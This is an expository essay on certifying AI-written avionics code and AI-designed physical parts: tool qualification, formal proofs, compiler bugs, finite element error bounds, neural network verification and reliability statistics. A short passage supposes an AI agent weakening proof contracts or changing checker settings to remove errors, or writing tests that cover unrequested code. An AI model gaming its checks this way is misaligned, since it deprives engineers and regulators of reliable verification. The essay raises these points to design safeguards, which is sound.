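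The company still runs its tests on the real flight computer and has to check timing, the compiler's output and any connections to handwritten code. Ansys, which sells the tool, estimates that level A software normally costs at least 3.5 times as much as level E software, but 1.75 times as much with SCADE. Ansys does not explain where the figures come from, but a large saving is plausible when verification costs so much.

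Pothon describes a bolder option in which the company tests the generator once on a representative set of diagrams and uses those results instead of repeating the low-level tests for every new version of the flight software. This makes sense only because the generator applies the same rules to every diagram. The input language is also deliberately narrow. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2025) explains that each diagram has only one possible meaning and that the generated code never contains a loop without a fixed limit.

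Approval covers only the translation from diagram to code. If an engineer leaves the wheels out of the reverser diagram, KCG will correctly translate it into code that ignores them. The tests based on the high-level requirements have to catch that mistake.

### Airbus's proofs in place of unit tests

DO-333, another companion standard, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. As long as its assumptions are true, the proof covers every set of inputs, rather than the single set that a test tries.

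Airbus began using proofs instead of unit tests, which check one small function at a time, before the standard existed. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the company had done this since 2002 for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. The rules of the time did not provide for such proofs, so Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept them as an alternative.

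An engineer first writes a contract for each function in formal logic, specifying what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe a real function that reports whether a data transfer has finished, is still running or has ended in error. It reads this status from a hardware register, and the contract requires it to read the register exactly once. A programmer writes the function in C, and a proof tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every value the register could hold. The register has 32 bits, so it can hold about 4.3 billion different values. A unit test would try a handful of them.

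A proof does not run the code, so there is no coverage to measure. DO-333 has four other requirements in its place:

- Every requirement has a proof, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it.
- The requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every possible input.
- Data flows through the code only as the design intended.
- The program contains no code that serves no requirement.

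Software can help with the completeness check. If the contract for the data transfer covered a busy channel and a failed one but not one that had finished normally, a tool could point out the gap. But no tool can find a requirement that nobody thought of. People also have to look for the unneeded code because, as Moy and Ledinot explain, no practical automatic method is sure to find all of it.

Airbus had written its high-level requirements in ordinary language, which a proof tool cannot use, so it continued to test how the functions worked together. It also still tested timing and the connection between software and hardware. Souyris and colleagues expect that the standard will always require some tests on the real computer. They add that a new aircraft often has new computers, and that the huge software test campaigns also find faults in the hardware. A company that replaces too many of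 these tests with proofs could lose that benefit without noticing.

Airbus has published little about the savings. Moy and Ledinot say only that proofs took less effort overall than unit tests, especially in maintenance, since the computer can repeat a proof after each change. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues reported that they had just introduced a more automated process on two medium-sized projects. Unit proof could handle about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs needed no human help once engineers had annotated the loops. The team was confident of a 50% gain in productivity for design and unit verification, which, taken literally, would cut costs by a third. The company had not met its target of a 75% cut.

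The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation had a similar experience when it used proofs to check that its flight-control software could cope with abnormal inputs. An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, so the company saved no work on the first release, but it saved about a month of work on each later one. Proofs would therefore suit AI-written code that changes often, as long as the contracts stay the same.

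### Hundreds of compiler bugs

Airbus's proofs cover the source code, but an aircraft runs the machine code compiled from it. Qualifying a compiler takes so much work that manufacturers rarely do it. Instead, they test the machine code and compare it with the source.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that compiler bugs were a serious concern. They built Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong.

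Researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tried, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a popular compiler, mistranslated a comparison so that the resulting program treated 1 as greater than 255. The compilers' developers already had large sets of standard tests, which had missed the bugs.

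The exception was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved mathematically that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time. They found no errors in its middle section, which makes the code more efficient, although they had found bugs in that section of all the other compilers.

CompCert still had bugs. Six were in the section that first interprets the source code, which the developers had not yet proved correct. Two more arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof was valid, but for a processor slightly different from the real one. In practice, the next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers. The main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the first section, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer find a program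 that the latest version mistranslated.

This is some of the best evidence that proofs remove errors in practice. It is also a good reason to keep testing, because random tests found the mistakes outside the proof or in its assumptions. By 2018 Airbus was introducing CompCert for level A software, which let it skip the usual comparison of source and machine code.

Yang and colleagues also warn that developers run into compiler bugs quite often when they compile unusual code, such as automatically generated code. A language model that imitates human programmers may mostly avoid these bugs, but an AI system that searches for the fastest possible code probably would not.

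### Could a language model qualify?

A manufacturer would have to qualify a language model at TQL-1 before using it to write level A code from requirements in English without the reviews that KCG makes unnecessary.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, but this common objection is the easiest to resolve. The model only has to generate the code once, and the aircraft then runs the same file on every flight. The manufacturer can also fix the model's version, settings and hardware so that the same request always gives the same code.

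Repeatable output can still be wrong, though. AdaCore can test QGen's rule for the limiter block on some examples and trust it on others, because QGen applies the same rule to all of them. A language model might write a thousand limiters correctly and then make a mistake when someone words the request differently. Testers have no written rule they could use to choose which wordings to try.

The lack of written rules is a much more serious obstacle. The model learned in training how to turn English into code, so its developer cannot list the steps of its method as requirements and test each one. A requirement such as "the code shall do what the request says" cannot replace them, because a request in English may have several meanings. Measuring coverage would not help either, because a neural network performs much the same arithmetic for every request. One test could run nearly all of its program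 code and reveal almost nothing about what it had learned.

DO-178C also requires engineers to trace the flight code back to its requirements, which is easier. The model can label each piece of code with the requirement it serves, and a reviewer can check the labels. If the model adds a feature nobody asked for, the coverage measurement should expose it, because no test derived from the requirements will run that code. This safeguard fails if the model also writes the tests and includes one for the extra feature, so a person would have to check that every test comes from a requirement.

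The problem with frequent updates is mainly the cost of qualifying the tool again. Pothon explains that when a company changes a qualified tool, it works out which parts it has to verify again. If AdaCore changed the limiter rule, it could focus on limiters and whatever depends on them. Retraining a language model can alter billions of numbers at once, and nobody could show that any ability was unaffected. The company would have to repeat the whole qualification or keep the old version. To keep the old version, it would need its own copy, because a supplier can change or withdraw a model that runs on the supplier's servers.

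A good service history would not make up for the missing rules. Pothon describes how a company could use one to raise a tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4, but his example is a checking tool. Under the present rules, TQL-1 seems out of reach for a language model that writes code from ordinary English.

The agencies also allow other arguments. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European guidance on aircraft software, lets a company propose an alternative to the standard, which must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and receive EASA's approval. Airbus's unit proofs are an encouraging precedent, but they took nine years to go from first use to a published standard, and it was much easier to explain why they should work.

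### Checking the code instead of approving the AI

The manufacturer can avoid the problem by leaving the language model unqualified and verifying everything it writes. DO-178C already treats human programmers this way, requiring reviews and tests of their code but no qualification of the programmers themselves.

If engineers do all of this checking by hand, AI-written code gets no exemption from tests, and the manufacturer saves only the cost of programming. The better option is to have a qualified tool do some of the checking. Airbus's proof tool checks a C function against a contract, and the proof is equally valid whether a person or an AI system wrote the function. A manufacturer could therefore drop the same unit tests for AI-written code that Airbus drops for human code. The proof tool needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, whereas the language model would have needed TQL-1.

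Pothon lists what a company must consider when it uses a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. The checks must cover everything the standard requires of the output. A proof that a function returns the right answer does not show that it finishes in time, so Airbus uses other programs to calculate the longest the software could run and the most memory it could use.

The company must also set up the checking tool correctly. For example, Airbus's proof tool assumes that no calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store, and a separate program, Astrée, checks that assumption. Without that check, the tool could approve code that fails in flight.

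The code and its check must also not be open to the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but they mention an earlier experiment in which independently written programs shared many errors. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily misread a requirement in the same way. A proof tool is a much better check than a second model because it works so differently from a language model.

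Finally, the unqualified tool must not interfere with the checker. This was a modest concern when both were ordinary programs, but an AI agent that can edit files might change the proof tool's settings, or weaken a contract to remove an error message, without anyone intending it. The company should run the checker on a separate machine and prevent the agent from altering the contracts.

### Letting AI write the proofs

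Even in Airbus's automated process, people had to help with some proofs, mostly by supplying loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a program repeats a step. For a loop that adds up ten sensor readings, a suitable invariant is that after i steps the total equals the sum of the first i readings. The proof tool checks that this is true at the start, when the total is zero, and that each step keeps it true. If both hold, the total after ten steps must be the sum of all ten readings.

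A language model could write these invariants without approval. If it suggested a false one, such as that the total is always positive, the proof would fail and the engineers would lose some time, but the tool would not accept bad code as a result. The same is true of the hints that people give the tool when it cannot finish a proof, as long as the tool checks every step and the hints cannot add new assumptions.

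If the proofs in Brahmi and colleagues' figures are spread evenly over the code, about 81% of it (0.9 × 0.9) needs no help beyond the loop invariants, another 9% needs hints, and the last 10% needs tests. An AI system that supplied all the hints and invariants could automate proofs for 90% of the code. Engineers would still have to test the rest, which is mostly low-level or unusual code that the proof tool cannot handle.

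The proof tool takes contracts as given, however, so it can miss errors in them. Suppose a language model writes a contract that requires only that the sensor function's result be between the smallest and largest numbers the computer can store. A function that always returns zero would satisfy it. A contract can also assume too much. If it assumes that a reading is both above 100 and below 50, no input meets the condition, and the tool can "prove" anything about the function.

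Airbus has people review its contracts by hand, and this review would matter even more if an AI system wrote the contracts. Reviewing them is a smaller job than checking all the code, but the reviewer must understand what the aircraft is supposed to do. For the reverser, the reviewer has to notice if the contract leaves out the wheels.

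## What a formal proof can say about a physical part

Airbus can prove things about a C function because the source code defines almost everything the function does. Nothing defines a metal bracket in the same way. An engineer who wants a proof about a bracket first has to describe it mathematically, with equations for how it bends and numbers for its size and strength. The proof then concerns that description, so every proof about a physical object has the same form:

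If the model of the world holds, and the inputs stay within their stated ranges, then the property holds.

### A proof about a simple arm

Suppose an AI system designs a bracket that is just a straight arm sticking out from a wall, with a pump hanging from its end. The arm is a rectangular bar of length L, width b and thickness h, and the pump pulls down with a force F. The stress is greatest at the wall, where the standard formula for a slender beam gives

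σ = 6FL / (bh²)

The engineers want to prove that the arm never bends permanently, so σ has to stay below the metal's yield strength. They assume a force of at most 1,000 newtons, a length of at most 100 mm, a width of at least 24.9 mm, a thickness of at least 9.9 mm and a yield strength of at least 260 megapascals (newtons per square millimetre). Stress rises with force and length and falls with width and thickness. The worst permitted case therefore combines the largest force and length with the smallest width and thickness:

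σ ≤ 6 × 1,000 × 100 / (24.9 × 9.9²) ≈ 246 megapascals

This is less than 260, which completes the proof. It covers every force up to 1,000 newtons and every arm within the tolerances, and no number of load tests could do that. But the premises come from measurement and experience, and any of them could be false:

| Premise | Where it comes from | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The yield strength is at least 260 megapascals | Tests that break metal samples | The factory heat-treated one batch wrongly |
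| The force never exceeds 1,000 newtons | The pump's weight and measured accelerations | A mechanic stands on the arm |
| The arm's dimensions are within tolerance | Inspection of finished arms | A worn tool cuts too deep |
| The arm can fail only by bending, as the formula describes | Experience with similar parts | Vibration cracks the arm at a stress well below yield |

If 260 megapascals is an A-basis allowable, up to 1% of the metal may be weaker than that, even with the proof. The formula squares the arm's thickness, so small errors in thickness matter a great deal. An arm 9 mm thick would reach about 297 megapascals and bend. The formula also leaves out the sharp corner where the arm meets the wall, which can raise the stress there considerably.

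A proof removes mistakes in the reasoning, such as an algebra error or an overlooked combination of extreme values. With some extra work, it can also remove the error from solving the equations approximately.

### How a coarse calculation sank Sleipner A

Few real structures have a formula as simple as the arm's, so engineers usually use finite element analysis, which only approximates the stress in each piece, or element, of the structure. A serious error in such an analysis led the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, to sink in August 1991.

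The base had 24 hollow cells, with triangular concrete frames called tricells where they met. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF traced the failure to a tricell wall. The design analysis had understated the shear stress, which makes neighbouring layers of material slide past each other, by 47%. The true stress was therefore about 1.9 times the calculated one (1/0.53), more than a safety factor of 1.5 would cover. The failure reduced the base to debris 220 metres down and caused a loss of about $700 million.

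*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, attributes the accident to how the designers arranged the steel reinforcement as well as to the faulty analysis. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the failed wall had no stirrups (steel loops that strengthen concrete against shear) because of the analysis error. With stirrups higher up the wall, or with certain other bars about half a metre longer, the tricell could have withstood about 20 more metres of water. The builder later tested eight full-scale sections, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the tests confirmed these causes.

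A hanging steel rod shows how a coarse calculation can be so inaccurate. If the rod weighs 1,000 newtons, the force in it is 1,000 newtons at the top and zero at the bottom. The simplest kind of element has the same stress throughout, so a model with one element gives the average force, 500 newtons, everywhere, which is half the true force at the top. With two elements, the calculated force at the top is 750 newtons, and with ten it is 950.

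NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out that the stresses in common finite element models balance the loads only approximately. Engineers therefore use smaller elements and check important forces by hand. For the rod, this check is easy because the ceiling must hold up the whole weight. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* uses the Sleipner analysis as an exercise in such checking.

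Guaranteed error bounds do the same job more rigorously. The true stresses in an elastic structure balance the loads everywhere, and they also belong to a deformation in which all the pieces still fit together. The usual finite element solution fits together but doesn't quite balance. A computer can calculate a second set of stresses that balances exactly but may not fit together. In 1947 William Prager and John Synge proved that

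(error of the first)² + (error of the second)² = (difference between the two)²

where each term measures energy over the whole structure. Nobody knows the two errors, but the computer can calculate the difference, and neither error can be larger than that. For the rod, the difference is 50% of the true stress with one element and 5% with ten. A bound that wide would probably have warned Sleipner's designers before anyone poured the concrete.

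The bounds require extra computation. The engineer has to calculate the second set of stresses, and needs a further calculation for each critical spot because the theorem limits only the overall error. If the bound is too wide, the elements have to be smaller. With simple elements, halving their size typically halves the error but multiplies their number by eight. Reducing a bound from 8% to 1% takes three halvings, or 8³ = 512 times as many elements. Engineers can avoid much of this increase by refining the mesh only where the error is large.

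A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to elastic structures that deform slightly. Real parts often fail because metal yields, surfaces slide against each other or cracks grow. These processes need different mathematics, and guaranteed bounds for them are harder to obtain or too wide to be useful.

### Bugs at the edges of proved software

A proof's premises can be false even when its reasoning is correct. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from software, where researchers can examine every premise. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) covers three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, each with a computer-checked proof of correctness.

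"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three such systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. The researchers also searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none in more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind, so the proofs had worked.

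One program relied on the operating system always delivering a client's whole request at once, and the server crashed when only part of one arrived. The algorithm in another required a reliable network, but its developers had connected it to one that sometimes duplicates messages, so an old message could arrive twice and overwrite newer data. Two bugs in a verification tool were more worrying because they could make it accept incorrect programs.

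Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the bugs fit the pattern of CompCert, whose remaining errors were also outside the proof or in its assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that skips the proved code and focuses on the connections, which are often only a few hundred lines long. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A manufacturer with a proof about the arm could similarly test the bending formula less and measure more thicknesses and loads.

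### Proofs about neural networks

An AI system may design a controller that is itself a neural network, and a proof then has to account for what the network has learned. In the most common type of network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. The whole network is a linear formula for any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, but the number of possible combinations makes the proof difficult.

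Researchers have long tested proof methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons that can be active or inactive, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues nevertheless used a program called Reluplex to prove useful properties of the networks, including that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

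Today's best programs calculate a range for each neuron's output and split the problem when the ranges are too wide. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the engineers need the sum to stay below 1.5. Each output is between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives a maximum of 2, and the proof fails. The program then treats positive and negative values of x separately. In each case one neuron outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

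*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports recent progress with this approach. The 186 questions about ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either with a proof or with an input that breaks the property. Even if all 209 unsettled questions were among the 400 about a group of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the program settled at least 191 of those 400.

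Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to analyse for reasons besides size. For one set of questions about image-classifying transformers, the designers deliberately kept the networks small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. Language models that can design parts have billions of parameters, so nobody should expect a proof that such a model always designs safely. Proving something about each design is much easier.

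The properties proved are also narrow. Many concern whether a classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. The proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, concern the advice it gives. They assume that the aircraft's sensors are right and that someone follows the advice.

The verification programs make mistakes too. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. Even so, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the program in fourth place gave 94.

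Rounding is one source of such errors. At a common level of precision, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 gets 100,000,000. If it then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents images that a real network misclassified because of rounding, although a verifier had ruled out misclassification. A sound verifier has to allow for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's.

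Rounding would hardly affect the result for the arm, because the arm's strength is nearly 6% above the calculated stress. Rounding matters when a guarantee has almost no margin, or when an attacker can search for the exact input that violates it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to control what AI systems do. In this scheme, a world model describes how an AI's output would affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the model. For the arm, the AI system would deliver a drawing with the proof that the stress stays below 260 megapascals. A small program could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust or understand the AI.

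The scheme depends on a good world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A surrogate model trained on stress simulations would be at level 1, while the beam formula could probably reach level 3.

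Good predictions alone do not move a learned model to a higher level. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argues that predictive accuracy is not enough to establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI system learn a simplified model alongside its detailed one, so that a program can reason about the simplified model and measure how far it departs from the detailed one.

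Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a faulty model. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step of a process. If a proof shows that the process is safe for n steps, it is actually safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this is about 90%. Someone still has to establish ε. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without an error.

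### Can anyone build the world model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach for now. He describes the software that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions.

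Biology is much harder. Dickson writes that in 2022 researchers could simulate a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

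In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the time examining the threats directly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might give an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting its exact value. She also recommends monitoring the system in use so that a simpler backup can take over when observations don't match the model.

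This reply works well for the arm, whose proof needs only a lower limit on strength and an upper limit on force. It works much less well for a new drug. A model that allowed for liver damage from every untested molecule would be sound but could never support a proof of safety. Making the model more precise would require the toxicity data that the manufacturer hoped to avoid collecting. Monitoring also helps little when a bracket snaps without warning or a drug's harm appears years later.

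Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that each engineering discipline already has formal models, grounded in physics and extensive experiments. Another commenter answered that engineers mostly rely on measurements and make things stronger than necessary to cover what their models leave out. Both are right. The beam formula follows from elastic theory, but the 260 megapascal figure comes from breaking samples. Even a very good model, like the one for the A380's wing, can overestimate strength by 3%.

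The dispute is partly about which properties to prove. One commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that supporters had suggested DNA-making machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that proving this is much easier than proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless. A proof can show that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, but biologists still have to determine whether the list contains everything dangerous.

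### What ARIA's programme has shown

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. It originally set out to demonstrate mathematical safety guarantees for AI in real uses, including physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would put more effort into tools for modelling and proof. General AI models were improving so quickly that ARIA saw less reason to fund specialised ones.

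The agency later cancelled a planned round of projects on systems in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and eight new projects share £22 million. This choice has good precedent. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

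ARIA attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software, and the thesis still lists medical devices and aircraft as possible later applications. The change therefore does not show that Dickson was right, but the programme has produced little evidence against his objection. In one project that ARIA highlights, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of supply chains. This is useful groundwork, but far from a proof that a part will not break. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to test the idea on physical products.

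### When proofs become cheap

In his 2024 exchange with Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so the work of writing a proof is becoming a poor reason to go without one.

For a single arm, a perfect proof is only slightly better than a handwritten one. Suppose each of the four premises in the table has a 1% chance of being false, and a handwritten proof has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake. The arm can fail only if a premise is false or the proof is wrong, so its chance of failure is at most 4.1%. A perfect proof would reduce that limit to 4%.

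Cheap proofs are more useful for deciding what to measure. An AI system could work backwards from the yield strength to find the thinnest arm that would still pass:

h = √(600,000 / (24.9 × 260)) ≈ 9.63 mm

An inspector would then know that the proof still covers an arm 9.7 mm thick, although that is outside the original tolerance, but might not cover one 9.6 mm thick. For a complicated part, an AI system could do this for hundreds of dimensions and pick out the few that need careful inspection.

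A manufacturer could also use the same measurements for many designs. Once it has established the strength of an alloy and the loads on an aircraft, an AI system could design a hundred arms and prove each one safe within those limits. This could save a lot of money because allowables are expensive to establish. This approach is less promising for printed metal, where each new shape may need its own samples.

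The specification still needs a person's judgement. Ammann writes that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding ways to help people examine them. An AI system could help by flagging loads the specification might have missed, such as a mechanic standing on the arm, but someone who knows the aircraft still has to judge whether that could happen. If it could, a specification that omits that load is dangerous even if no AI system deliberately exploits the gap.

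A regulator could reasonably drop tests that only repeat a proved calculation. If the arm's proof includes guaranteed error bounds, measuring its stress under a light load adds very little. Loading a finished arm until it fails adds more, because it checks the strength, the dimensions and the assumption about how the arm fails in a single test.

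## How long a track record would have to be

Suppose an AI system has designed a thousand brackets, each with a different shape. The manufacturer has loaded one of each, and all carried the required load. The manufacturer will reasonably ask why it has to test the next design.

By the 3/n rule, a thousand clean results leave room for up to 0.3% of the system's designs to be bad, with 95% confidence. That is an upper bound, not a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for the best guess. If an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a design method and then sees n successes in a row, the chance that the next design is also good is

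(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After a thousand successes, the probability that the next design is good is 1,001/1,002, so the chance that it is bad is about 0.1%. After ten successes, the chance of a bad design is about 8%.

A risk of 0.3% may be acceptable for a bracket that holds a reading light. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests, or about 820 years at ten a day.

A good test record is also weak evidence of how often a part fails in service. A bracket can pass its load test and still crack once in ten thousand flights. For the most dangerous failures of an airliner's systems, the usual requirement is less than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that this still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive. But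 showing that one system meets it would take about three billion failure-free hours, which those 1,000 aircraft would need a thousand years to accumulate if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software, and engineers still cite them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten.

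Engineers could also try to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military command system. By the 130th failure, the engineers had tested for almost 12 times as long as they had by the 40th, but the estimated average time to the next failure was less than four times as long.

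Their other result concerns a program that has never failed. If it has run for t₀ hours, and the assessor has no other information, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An assessor would have to observe a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of lasting another billion.

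Neither paper rules out such reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some exist, but argue that nobody can know a product is one of them until it has seen a great deal of use. The argument applies equally to human and AI designers, but a human team might produce one new flight computer in a decade and leave it in service for thirty years. If an AI system produces a new version every month, perhaps none will build up much of a record.

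### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually has information besides the record of operation, such as simulations or proofs. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two while assuming as little else as possible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

Driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to build a car a hundred times safer, and its checks before road testing make an assessor 90% sure that it has succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

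The assessor has not said how bad the car might be in the other 10% of cases, so the method assumes the possibility that makes a clean record least reassuring, which is a car only just worse than a human driver. A much worse car would probably have had a fatal crash already, so a clean record would nearly rule it out.

The odds that the car met its goal therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Let p be the human fatality rate per mile and ε the company's goal. Every mile without a fatality favours the safer car slightly, and after n such miles the odds have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n). The number of miles needed is

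n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million

The 3/n rule would require 275 million miles, so the assessor's initial confidence reduces the required driving by three quarters. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles.

The saving is justified only if the 90% figure is well supported. Littlewood and Strigini complain that software engineers have often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence, and a supplier of AI design tools could easily do the same. The method also cannot show that the rate is lower than the company's original goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor had no view about rates below that goal.

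Software certification may already depend on this kind of reasoning. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that the reviews and tests in DO-178C work by making people confident that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If that confidence is c, and a faulty program would fail on any one flight with probability q, the chance of n flights without a failure is

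c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the flights add up. If c is 99%, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even over a hundred million flights. This would explain how regulators can sensibly approve software after perhaps a thousand test flights. Rushby and colleagues offered it as a theory to test, and nobody had yet established what value of c the standard justifies.

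For an AI-designed component, c would have to come mostly from checks on that component, such as a proof. The designer's thousand earlier successes can add to c only if they are relevant to the new design.

### When earlier successes stop counting

The simple formulas assume that the next design comes from the same population as the first thousand. If those were all brackets and the next is a landing-gear strut, their track record may provide almost no evidence about the strut. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are, and ask whether building an automatic landing system is like building a fly-by-wire one. Engineers can compare two brackets by their loads, stresses and materials, as the FAA does, but it is much harder to tell whether two tasks are equally difficult for a neural network.

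Even a mild change in operating conditions can make old evidence much less valuable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Although the car is unchanged and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper criticises the common practice of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it, and a discount of this sort seems fairer than either.

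The designs also have to succeed or fail independently. An AI system that underestimates the stress at sharp corners will do so in every bracket with a sharp corner. Suppose the thousand brackets belong to 20 families, and a flaw in one bracket would appear in every other bracket in its family. The manufacturer then has 20 independent results instead of 1,000, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

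Components from separate designers may not fail independently either, especially if the designers are AI systems that learned from much the same data. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

An assessor who suspects that test results are correlated may lose confidence as a failure-free record grows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can happen under conservative assumptions, because a system that is not quite reliable enough can also produce a very long run of successes if its results are strongly correlated.

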